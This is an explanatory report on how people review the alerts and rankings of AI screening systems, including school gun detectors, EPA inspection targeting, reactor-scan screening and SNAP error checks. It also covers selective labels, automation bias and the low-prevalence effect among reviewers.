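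The supervisor audits alerts that analysts have already confirmed, so the audit can catch a false alarm, but an alert that an analyst wrongly rejected doesn't get the same second look. The extra confirmation for MARS notifications has the same bias. Both organisations check most carefully for false accusations, which is understandable because a landowner or company will complain about being wrongly accused but not about going undetected.

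MapBiomas (2022) reports that it validated and refined 69,796 alerts in 2021, or about 280 per working day. It gives no matching count of rejected alerts, so the precision of the incoming alerts is unknown. The figure shows how much work the reviewers completed, but gives little indication of how many mistakes they prevented.

Some clearing never reaches the analysts. MapBiomas publishes only areas of at least 0.3 hectares. It also says that only one of its source systems produces alerts for grassland and other treeless vegetation, and that this system covers only the Cerrado. The Pampa, in Brazil's far south, is largely grassland and accounts for 0.1% of the country's deforested area in the 2021 figures. Little vegetation may have been lost there, or the source systems may not have been set up to detect the kind that was lost, and reviewing the alerts more carefully could not show which.

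Even a correct alert can lead to a wrong accusation. MapBiomas matches each alert against government land registers, but it publishes all loss of native vegetation without judging whether the loss was legal or who was responsible. A landowner with a valid permit could therefore appear in an accurate alert. The agency or bank has to check for permits before it acts. Otherwise, the landowner could face an undeserved fine or lose a loan. A false alarm over a harvested timber plantation could do the same harm.

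### Gun alerts in schools

Weapon detection software searches images from a school's security cameras for guns. If a flagged gun is real, every minute of checking gives an attacker more time, so reviewers can't wait days for another image, as a methane analyst can.

On 9 December 2025, a system made by ZeroEyes flagged a student in camouflage clothing at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. A police report quoted in News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025) says he was holding a clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle". Human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025), and the school went into lockdown.

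In *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*, a summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*, Zalaznick writes that an officer then searched classrooms and found neither the person nor any sign of a disturbance. Dispatchers later told the officer that, after a closer look at the image, the suspected rifle might be a band instrument. News 6 instead reports that officers recognised the instrument when they reviewed the cameras. In both accounts, people with more time to look at the same scene reached a different answer from the first reviewers.

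The reviewers were wrong about the clarinet, but calling the police may still have been reasonable. The reasoning behind EPRI's threshold rule applies to people too. If ignoring a real gun would be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer should call the police whenever the chance of a real gun is above about 0.1%. Most of the alarms that a sensible reviewer confirms could then be false. This calculation has to include all the consequences of a false alarm, such as frightened children and the risk that armed officers hurt someone. A reviewer may also overestimate the chance that an object is a gun when the image is already labelled as one.

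Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland uses a different product, Omnilert. The district's safety staff cancel or validate each alert and call the police only for those they validate. The Baltimore Banner, a local newspaper, reports that a state inspector general found the system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. Without review, the district might have called the police thousands of times over harmless objects. The share of alerts that showed real guns could be somewhat higher than 1%, though, since some cancelled alerts could have shown guns carried by police officers.

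The same product missed a real attack. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot a girl dead, injured a boy and then killed himself. Omnilert's chief executive said the software did not detect the gun because of the shooter's position relative to the cameras, according to GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville*. No reviewer could have corrected this because the software raised no alert to review.

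### When the right decision doesn't arrive

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert flagged a student outside Kenwood High School. This was the best-known false alarm in Baltimore County, and the reviewers judged it correctly. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
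| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The student told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him. They found a crisp packet. He later went into therapy, and he now avoids the benches where he had been sitting.

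The principal did not know that the safety staff had cancelled the alert. The alert had gone to five people from the school system and ten from the police. The district says that administrators outside the safety office receive alerts and cancellations only to keep them informed. The principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation, which arrived as another text. The principal noticed it only after speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

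This happened because an alert could reach the police without going through the reviewers. Faster or more accurate review would not have prevented it, since the reviewers needed only about two minutes and their decision was available for 11 minutes before the principal called the school's police officer. The reviewers stopped the alert on their end, but anybody who had received the unreviewed version could still pass it to the police, and the cancellation depended on people noticing a text message. By the time the case reached the first officer, it had become a report of a person with a weapon and no longer included the reviewers' conclusion.

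Sending unreviewed alerts to a principal lets people in the building start to protect themselves a minute or two earlier if the gun is real. A district could keep sending these alerts but make the cancellation replace the alert on the same screen, and have the police check with the safety office before they send anyone. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that they all see the same thing, and that senior staff and police train together twice a year. The district's own first response relied mainly on reminders and annual training, which help but leave open the second way of reaching the police.

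Even the cause of the original error is in dispute. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of the student's hand. The inspector general also found no bias in the software, reasoning that it looks at objects and ignores race. The student is Black, and the student's grandfather still believes race played a part. He asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The inspector general's reasoning doesn't fully answer him, because a system that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Checking for this would require comparing false alarms across groups.

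In the methane system, by contrast, the handover fails after the UN confirms a leak, because its warning goes unanswered. The IEA says that nearly a third of emission sources receive a response in countries that have named an official to handle the notifications. In the 14 notified countries without one, the rate is 2%. There, the UN sends its report to the country's representative at the UN Environment Programme and hopes that it reaches someone who can contact the operator. Naming an official probably helps, but the governments that do so may already have been more willing to act, which could explain part of the gap.

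The IEA proposes voluntary deadlines for each step after a notification arrives. For the largest and most persistent leaks, a government would assign an official within 24 hours, notify the operator within another 24, and finish the whole response in 30 days.

MARS can check whether a notification had any effect, because satellites keep passing over the site. A gas disposal facility at Hassi Messaoud in Algeria had been leaking methane since at least 1999. The UN began sending notifications based on MARS-S2L detections in June 2024, Algeria named officials to respond to them, and the UN team trained people in the country. The leak, which Mateo-Garcia and colleagues estimated at about 27,500 tonnes of methane a year, stopped on 14 October 2024. Later satellite images showed no plume, and the operator confirmed that it had acted because of the notifications.

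## What the AI sets aside without review

Analysts for the UN's methane service found 27% of their verified plumes by searching the images themselves, without a flag from the model. At many organisations, nobody does this second search. An environmental agency may rank thousands of sites by risk and inspect only those near the top, or a nuclear plant may have software clear most of a scan and pass the rest to an analyst. Nobody then checks what the software ranked low or cleared, at least for some time, so its mistakes there can go unnoticed.

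### Why the misses stay hidden

In the example of 10,000 condition reports, the classifier flags 190 of the 200 serious ones, a recall of 95%. Suppose staff check every flagged report without error and never open the others. They find 190 serious reports and know of no more, so recall calculated from the plant's records is 190 out of 190, or 100%.

A much worse classifier would have the same apparent recall. The table adds two invented versions with stricter thresholds.

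| Reports flagged | Serious reports among them | Precision | Recall in the plant's records | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,170 | 190 | 16% | 100% | 95% |
| 400 | 160 | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| 125 | 100 | 80% | 100% | 50% |

The last version leaves half of the serious reports unread, but a manager with only these records would prefer it because it wastes the least time on false alarms.

### Ranking hazardous-waste sites

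The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released the 2025 edition of its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, which lists its AI projects, in February 2026. Only one tool in the inventory is both in use and classed as high-impact, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). The tool ranks large generators of hazardous waste so that EPA can decide which to inspect. Large generators are sites that each month produce at least a tonne of hazardous waste or more than a kilogram of the most dangerous kinds.

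The tool is probably a version of a model that University of Chicago researchers began developing with EPA in 2015. *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone, 2018) describes an early version. The researchers trained it on 15 years of records with tens of thousands of variables, including each site's location, industry and history under hazardous-waste law and other laws such as the Clean Air Act. The method combines many decision trees, each of which sorts sites by a series of questions. One tree might first split sites by whether anyone inspected them last year, then by whether they had a violation in the last five years or shipped more than five tons of waste. The resulting risk score estimates how likely an inspection is to find a severe violation.

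People still choose which sites to inspect. Greenstone intended states to consult the scores when they drew up their inspection plans, and an inspector has to visit a site to establish a violation. It is less clear how closely inspectors follow such scores. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* outlines a trial, proposed in 2026, that would give inspectors access in stages to a similar model for air pollution and record how their choices change.

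The researchers first tested the model on past data, training it on records from 2000 to 2013 and comparing its ranking of sites for 2014 with what inspectors found that year. The model's selections would have raised the detection of severe violations by about 50%. Regulators remained unconvinced, according to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab, so the researchers proposed a field test. EPA and the model each selected half of the large generators to inspect. In Greenstone's preliminary results, inspectors found severe violations at 22% of the sites EPA selected and 40% of those the model selected. In later summaries, the researchers put the improvement at 79% or 82% and say that EPA then adopted the model nationwide.

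The best argument for ranking sites is that inspectors can't visit them all. Most sites went uninspected long before EPA had a model, and an agency that stops ranking will still need some other method to choose which sites to skip. The model should therefore be compared with the old way of choosing, and it did much better than that for the same number of visits.

The size of the benefit is less certain. EPA made about 1,190 of these inspections in the 2017 fiscal year, and Greenstone calculates that the model would have found 214 more severe violators with the same resources. The calculation applies the 40% rate to every visit, but the rate would probably fall as inspectors worked further down the list. Data Science for Social Good, a fellowship programme that built a model for the same inspections, found a lower proportion of violations at lower risk scores.

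The 40% is also a measure of precision, the share of visited sites that had severe violations. To calculate what share of all severe violators inspectors found, EPA would need to know how many there were among the sites that neither it nor the model chose.

For large generators, an older rule limits the harm from a low score. EPA expects inspectors to visit each one at least once in five years, unless it has approved a different plan for the state. *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026), by EPA's Office of Inspector General, reports that inspectors visited 5,499 of 6,827 large generators, or 81%, from 2020 to 2024, and that those sites produced about 94% of the hazardous waste. At most large sites, a low score could delay an inspection but not prevent it. The other 1,328 sites had no inspection in five years. They very likely include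 many violators, because more than half of the 8,800 inspections in that period found at least one violation. That count covers a much broader category than the severe violations the model predicts.

EPA sets no such schedule for smaller generators. If it extended the ranking to them, a site with a low score might wait indefinitely. This could also weaken deterrence. EPA OIG gives the chance of discovery as one of the main reasons companies obey the law, so a company that worked out that its site would always rank low would have less reason to comply.

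### Training on the sites that inspectors chose

A model trained on inspection history has data on violations only where inspectors went. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for this problem, in which the correct answer is known only for cases that someone chose to examine. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its main example. A court can observe whether a defendant commits a crime while awaiting trial only if it releases the defendant, so it has no such data for the people it detained. The paper also cites lending research in which testing an algorithm on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of its accuracy for all applicants.

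An invented example shows how this can distort a ranking. A region has 1,000 chemical plants and 1,000 metal workshops, and 20% of each are severe violators. Inspectors have visited 500 chemical plants and found 100 violators, but they have visited only 20 workshops and found four. If engineers count every uninspected site as clean, the model will estimate the risk at 10% for a chemical plant and 0.4% for a workshop. Inspectors who follow its ranking will return to the chemical plants, and the uninspected workshops will still be counted as clean.

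Training on inspected sites alone gives 20% for both, which is right in this case, but the method depends on the 20 inspected workshops being typical of the other 980. If inspectors chose those 20 because neighbours had complained, the rate among them would probably be too high. If they chose the ones nearest the office, the rate could be too high or too low.

Inspectors often know things that the records leave out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that when the person choosing cases has such information, the data may be compatible with a range of values for an algorithm's performance, however many cases there are. Getting a single value requires two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded data, those chosen must be no different on average from those left out, and every kind of case must have had some chance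 of being chosen. The first assumption fails if an inspector follows up a complaint that isn't in the recorded data, and the second fails if an agency never visits metal workshops.

Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model multiplies one feature of a case by a number, θ, to get its score. Once in use, the model selects only one kind of case, and all of those turn out to be positive. A higher θ always fits these results better, so retraining pushes θ to the highest value allowed. The model never selects the cases that might have justified a lower value, so their outcomes never enter the data.

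The hazardous-waste researchers ran their field test because of this problem. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, their summary of the project, explains that the training data covered only about 2% of sites, so nobody could tell whether the gain on past data (46% in this account) would hold for the others. The field test showed a larger gain of 79%, which is good evidence that selective labels had not ruined the model for large generators. But the test added no labels for sites that neither side picked. Inspecting a few low-ranked sites at random would add some, though inspectors would find nothing severe at most of them.

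### Wrong labels and classes that don't fit

Even an inspected site can have the wrong label. *Beyond Ads* (2021), a paper on algorithms in law and public policy, cites evidence that two health inspectors could give the same restaurant drastically different scores. A model trained on such scores may direct more inspections to areas with the strictest inspectors, who then find more violations and appear to confirm the model's ranking. The paper warns agencies not to use these algorithms for inspections until they can identify and correct wrong labels.

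Hazardous-waste data could have the same flaw. EPA's watchdog found that the number of violations inspectors identified varied widely between states, and location is one of the model's inputs. Some of this variation must reflect the sites, since states have different industries. But if some reflects how strict inspectors are, the model may rank a mediocre site in a strict state above a dangerous one in a lenient state.

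An accurate label can also leave out what matters. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) studied prototype models for finding violations of US water-pollution law. They found that arbitrary differences between states affected which facilities the national programme focused on. The prototype classifier also did not account for how far a facility's pollution exceeded the limit. Suppose one factory has a 90% chance of exceeding its limit by 5%, and another has a 30% chance of exceeding it by 500%. A ranking by the chance of a violation puts the first factory on top, although the second has an expected excess more than 30 times as large. If inspectors follow this ranking and have time for only one visit, they will go to the wrong factory even though both probabilities are correct. EPA's hazardous-waste model partly avoids this problem because it predicts only severe violations.

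### EPA's other screening tools

EPA's inventory has two more entries in or near the high-impact class, both at an earlier stage. One tool would search leases and documents, photographs and videos about renovation work for signs of lead paint violations. EPA also wants AI to draft enforcement actions in such cases and says the government will make the final decision. This protects people from false accusations, but it doesn't help a tenant whose lease the AI wrongly passes over unless staff also read some of the leases in which it found no problem.

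The other tool, BriefCam, is a pilot that picks out segments and still images from surveillance recordings for EPA's criminal investigators. EPA describes it as "presumed high-impact but not determined high-impact". An agent could still watch the whole recording, but the software is meant to make that unnecessary. Outsiders have difficulty assessing any of these tools, partly because EPA has refused to release its impact assessments. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) challenges that refusal.

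EPA doesn't class its literature tools as high-impact, but they can affect rules that apply to the whole country. When the agency revises its air-quality standards, a model ranks the collected scientific studies by priority for review. National Law Review lists this tool as already in use and gives no accuracy figure for it. The ranking changes only the order of work if scientists read the entire list, but if they follow a rule for stopping early, they set aside every study below that point.

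The finished review won't show which studies are missing, because it draws only on the studies that people read. Losing one of 30 studies with similar results would hardly matter. But a model could give a low rank to the only study that found harm at a low level of pollution, perhaps because the study used an unusual method or unfamiliar terms, and omitting it could change the standard.

The use of AI in chemical assessments is at an earlier stage, or at least less documented. *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews* (E&E News) quotes an official who says the agency is evaluating AI for reviewing new chemicals and informing risk evaluations. In March 2026, PEER, a public employees' group, asked EPA for records on AI screening tools used in chemical assessments, but the request doesn't prove that the tools affected any decision. EPA's published strategy also proposes using AI to screen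 studies for quality against fixed criteria. This is riskier than ranking if studies that fail are dropped altogether, because criteria written for familiar methods may exclude a sound study that uses a new one.

### Clearing scans of reactor heads

The argument for ranking inspections is that nobody could visit every site anyway. This doesn't apply to scans of nuclear reactor heads, because analysts used to examine all the data. The AI therefore has to be compared with a complete search by human analysts, who get tired.

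A reactor head is the thick steel lid of the reactor. It has 60 to 80 small openings for the tubes that operators use to control the nuclear reaction, and heat and pressure can crack the metal around these openings. While the reactor is shut down, a probe moves over the inside of each opening and records ultrasound echoes. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) compares the data from one head to a strip four miles long, on which signs of a problem might fill a quarter of an inch. Analysts review the data in shifts around the clock. At an estimated 90 minutes for each opening, one head takes 90 to 120 hours.

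EPRI's model marks areas of the ultrasonic data that may contain a flaw. EPRI trained it on scans of cancelled or decommissioned components and added artificial flaws to give it more examples. In field trials, it flagged about 3% of the data on average, even though EPRI had set it to favour detection over avoiding false alarms. On the four-mile strip, this leaves analysts about 630 feet to read. EPRI also froze the model after qualification, so it always gives the same output for the same data.

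Ringhals in Sweden became the first plant to rely on it, in 2025. Its owner, Vattenfall, wanted the AI to screen all the data before analysts saw any of it, which EPRI's staff considered "kind of an aggressive first step". Sweden requires a blind test for new inspection methods, using metal pieces with flaws whose positions the examiners don't know. The AI had to find every flaw before the analysts could begin their part, and it did. The analysts then received the flagged areas along with the full data, and every analyst passed.

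How much this proves depends on the number of flaws, which EPRI Journal does not give. If there were 30, a model that misses 10% of such flaws would have a 4% chance of finding them all, and a model that misses 5% would have about a 20% chance. Flaws made for a test may also be easier or harder to detect than real cracks.

During the first inspection at Ringhals, analysts didn't trust the AI and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it wasn't missing anything, and at the next shutdown they relied on it from the start. The full review was a sensible precaution, and few of the systems described so far have had one. It may still have been weak evidence that the AI doesn't miss flaws, because real flaws are so rare that several days of scans might contain none. In that case, the analysts would have learned that the AI clears sound metal correctly, but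 not whether it flags cracks.

The AI could still be better than the old method. EPRI says that fatigue affects analysts and that it matters whether they are at the start or end of a shift, but the article gives no miss rate for analysts working alone. EPRI also developed the tool, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The scans remain on file, so an analyst who later suspects a crack can go back to data that the AI cleared, whereas a waste site that nobody inspects has no such record.

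According to the article, regulators support these uses because analysts stay involved, and fully automated analysis would need much more evidence. But an analyst can take part in every inspection and still never look at the 97% of the data that the AI did not flag.

### Reviewing some unflagged cases as well

People can also review unflagged cases, but this helps only if they can recognise what the AI missed. A model trained on reviewers' past decisions tends to repeat their mistakes, and people and software that use the same evidence are limited by the same gaps in it. If an ultrasonic probe fails to record a crack, neither the AI nor the analyst can find it in the data.

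A check also overstates the AI's recall when the reader misses the same reports the AI missed. Suppose someone reads all 8,830 unflagged reports in the 10,000-report example. If this reader catches 90% of serious reports, whether or not the AI caught them, they will find nine of the ten it missed. But the AI may have missed those ten because vague wording hides the problem, and the same wording could mislead a person. If the reader finds only four, the plant will calculate a recall of 190 out of 194, or 98%, when the true figure is 95%.

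A simulation from another field gives some idea of what reviewing unflagged cases can add. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compares ways of checking cases before payment in SNAP, the US programme that helps poorer households buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the total. The simulation is based on errors that state auditors found by thoroughly investigating random samples of households, so it includes errors that an AI reading the file could not detect.

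Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a case's documents and that 80% of its flags are correct. Reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and fix 80% of the real errors they check. Flags alone can therefore remove at most 64% of visible errors. They cannot remove errors that leave no trace in the documents, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. An ordinary check takes ten minutes for each part of a case and has a 50% chance of finding and fixing the errors there, including those the AI could not detect.

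The table shows the results for the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) that started at or above 6%.

| Review method | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Ordinary review, riskiest cases first | 25 |
| AI flags, then ordinary review of unflagged cases | 26 |

California's error rate quickly falls below 6% when reviewers check only the cases the AI flags. In Massachusetts, reviewers run out of flagged cases while the error rate is still too high, and only ordinary review can reduce it further. The combined method also uses risk scores to set the order of work, but the order mainly affects the cost. The seven extra jurisdictions get below 6% because people look for errors in cases the AI did not flag.

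Where both methods reached the target, ordinary review alone still typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method, because reviewers spent so much time searching cases with nothing wrong. These figures depend on the AI's accuracy, which Chohlas-Wood assumed rather than measured. When he changed the kinds of error the AI could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 14 to 27 jurisdictions below 6%, while the combined method brought 25 to 27. Ordinary review of unflagged cases therefore helps most when an agency has overestimated its AI.

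The District of Columbia was the only jurisdiction that the combined method failed to bring below 6%. It needed to remove about 57% of its errors by value but removed 55%. One reason is that reviewers in the simulation check only the flagged problem and never search the rest of the file. They might correct a mistyped wage but miss a second job in the same household.

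## How the AI's answer changes a reviewer's judgement

In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, an ordinary check has the same chance of finding an error whether or not the AI has already examined the case and found nothing. Automation bias may lead a real reviewer to search less carefully after learning that the AI found nothing, or to accept a wrong answer from the AI.

Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong answer. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both. The two overlap when a classifier labels every report, because "not serious" on a serious report is both a wrong answer and a missing warning.

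*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reports little direct evidence from nuclear safety reviews, so most of the evidence comes from medicine and aviation. In flight simulators, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, even though they had said they would not. Stein also describes two incidents in Iraq in 2003 in which US Patriot missile crews fired on a British and an American aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis blamed training that put too little emphasis on checking the system's classifications, as well as unwarranted trust in them.

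Trusting the AI more than oneself can be reasonable. In the example of 10,000 condition reports, 2% are serious, but only 0.11% of the reports the classifier doesn't flag are serious. A reviewer who knows this should want stronger evidence before objecting to a "not serious" label. The reviewer makes a mistake by demanding more evidence than is justified by the AI's record and the harm from missing a serious report, or by not looking at the evidence at all.

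### Ability and reluctance

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell serious cases from harmless ones from the reviewer's willingness to call a case serious. It uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of serious reports that the reviewer calls serious, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless reports that the reviewer calls serious. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures ability, and the criterion, c, measures reluctance:

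d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. The theory assumes each report leaves the reviewer with a stronger or weaker impression of seriousness. Impressions from harmless reports form one bell curve, and those from serious reports form another, further along the scale. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′. The reviewer calls a report serious when the impression is stronger than a threshold, c, which is measured from halfway between the centres. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to call reports serious.

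Suppose a reviewer judges some reports without help, then judges similar ones that the AI has labelled "not serious".

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI's answer | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| After seeing "not serious" | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 |

The reviewer now misses twice as many serious reports but also raises fewer false alarms, so d′ has barely changed. The reviewer can still tell the reports apart about as well as before, but has become more reluctant to object.

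Applied to the 8,830 unflagged reports, the change means that the reviewer finds six of the ten serious ones instead of eight, and wrongly objects to about 706 harmless ones instead of 1,764. Whether that is an improvement depends on the costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best criterion. If correct decisions have no separate value, the reviewer should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a serious report as from a harmless one, where

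β = (harmless reports / serious reports) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If a false alarm costs $100 and a miss costs $1,000,000, the best β is 882 × 0.0001, or about 0.09. Under the bell-curve assumption, the reviewer's actual β is e raised to the power d′ × c, which was 1 without the AI's answer and about 2.6 with it. The reviewer was already much too reluctant to object, and seeing the AI's answer made them more reluctant. If a miss cost only $2,400, the best β would be about 37, and the reviewer would object too often with or without the AI's answer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore treats over-reliance on AI and reflexive suspicion of it as opposite mistakes in placing the criterion.

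The formulas don't work when a reviewer gets everything right. Catching five errors out of five, for example, gives a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds half a hit and one case, which turns 5/5 into 5.5/6, or 92%. Even then, d′ is only a rough estimate with so few cases.

### What professionals do with a wrong answer

Most of the best experiments on wrong AI answers test doctors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had made systematically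 biased.

| | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. If these effects held for any mixture of the two, AI without explanations would lower overall accuracy once the biased model made more than about a fifth of the predictions. The explanations were of a commonly used image-based type. The 2.3-point difference they made to accuracy with the biased model could easily be due to chance.

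*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong answers even more closely. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They believed that a new AI product had suggested a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

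| Experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test using only correct suggestions would not have shown most of the benefit of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced group was wrong more than half the time. The experiment doesn't show how often wrong suggestions mislead reviewers in hospitals, where a product that was wrong on 30% of images would probably not stay in use for long.

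A test with a real classifier gives a better idea of the balance between benefit and harm. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined the same 200 cases of possible knee injury twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without. They decided from MRI scans and the patient's history whether a ligament had torn. The AI showed a confidence level with each diagnosis, and the researchers warned the clinicians not to rely completely on the AI.

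Accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. Readers can also use the published counts to compare the cases the AI got right with those it got wrong.

| | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (about 91% of judgements) | 88% | 99% |
| AI wrong (about 9% of judgements) | 77% | 67% |

The clinicians made 290 mistakes when using the AI. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had judged the same scan correctly without it. The researchers attribute all 132 to automation bias. This is probably somewhat too many, because people don't always give the same answer to a hard scan twice. In about 60 other judgements, the clinician went from wrong to right even though the AI was wrong, and the AI is unlikely to have caused those corrections.

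Without the AI, the clinicians made about 1,020 mistakes, so the AI removed many more errors than it caused. Still, 45.5% of the remaining errors were ones a clinician would have avoided alone, and a hospital that looks only at average accuracy will not notice them. The clinicians didn't notice them either. The researchers interviewed 20 of the 40, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them.

None of these experiments shows whether people would follow a wrong answer from a colleague just as readily. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and the researchers chose at random whether to say that a colleague or an AI had given it. The mark was always either too harsh (the student deserved 8) or too lenient (the student deserved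 2). The teachers also received a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark with simple arithmetic.

Many still gave marks close to the 5. When the harsh mark supposedly came from a colleague, the teachers' own marks were 1.4 points away from the fair one on average, compared with 1.6 points when it supposedly came from an AI. That difference of 0.2 points, or about 14%, rose to 0.3 points, or 22%, after the researchers adjusted for subject, county and the teachers' characteristics. With the lenient mark, the teachers were 1.9 points away for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI. This difference could be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

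The teachers corrected errors poorly whether the source was labelled as a colleague or an AI. Under the colleague's name, about half or more of the original three-point error remained on average, and the AI label added a few tenths of a point to that in one direction only. Much of what is called automation bias may be a general tendency to stay near any number already on the page.

Goulas and colleagues found that the effect of the AI label on harsh marks was largest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. They warn that some differences between groups are uncertain. Still, an organisation shouldn't assume that its most technically confident staff will be the most sceptical reviewers.

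Their explanation for the effect is less convincing. They calculate that teachers' belief in the AI's ability accounts for about 73% of the effect. But the teachers rated the AI's ability only after giving their marks, and on average they rated it below a colleague's, even for the harsh mark. It is hard to see how a lower opinion of the AI could have made them defer to it more.

The teachers and clinicians were all professionals, but they worked on test cases that affected no real student or patient. Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee better results than a lay person's. DHInsights, a health technology publication, reports experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which doctors judged a treatment for patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, patients recovered equally often without the treatment, but the doctors did not notice that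 it had no effect. Their results closely matched those of lay people in an earlier study.

### When serious cases are rare

The low base rate that produces so many false alarms also makes reviewers more likely to miss real cases, because people miss a target more often when it is rare. In the best-known experiment, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Trained radiologists and US airport screeners are also susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

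*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, but sensitivity did not change reliably. Like the invented reviewer, people could still tell targets from harmless items but wanted more evidence before reporting one. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

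The true effect may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results. The researchers could also get usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. In most of the experiments, 2–5% of images contained a target. Few experiments used rates below 1%, the range for unflagged condition reports.

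Feedback made the effect stronger. When people learned after every image whether they had been right, they were nearly always told that they had correctly found nothing, which probably taught them to expect nothing. Plant screeners seldom get such quick feedback, so they may be less affected than people in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues also describe the opposite effect in some classification tasks without feedback, where people gradually count more cases as belonging to the rare class. A screener who rarely saw a serious report might begin to call minor ones serious.

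The problem persists without feedback if people already know that targets are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which university students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students had feedback only while practising, but the researchers told them what share of each batch was cancerous. When that share was 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

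Taking a majority vote made this slightly worse. If each of three reviewers independently catches a serious case with probability p, a majority catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

A majority vote among three reviewers catches more serious cases than a single reviewer only if each reviewer catches more than half of them. If each catches 80%, the majority catches about 90%, but if each catches 30%, the majority catches only 22%. A shared reluctance to object can therefore make three reviewers less effective than one, at least when the majority decides.

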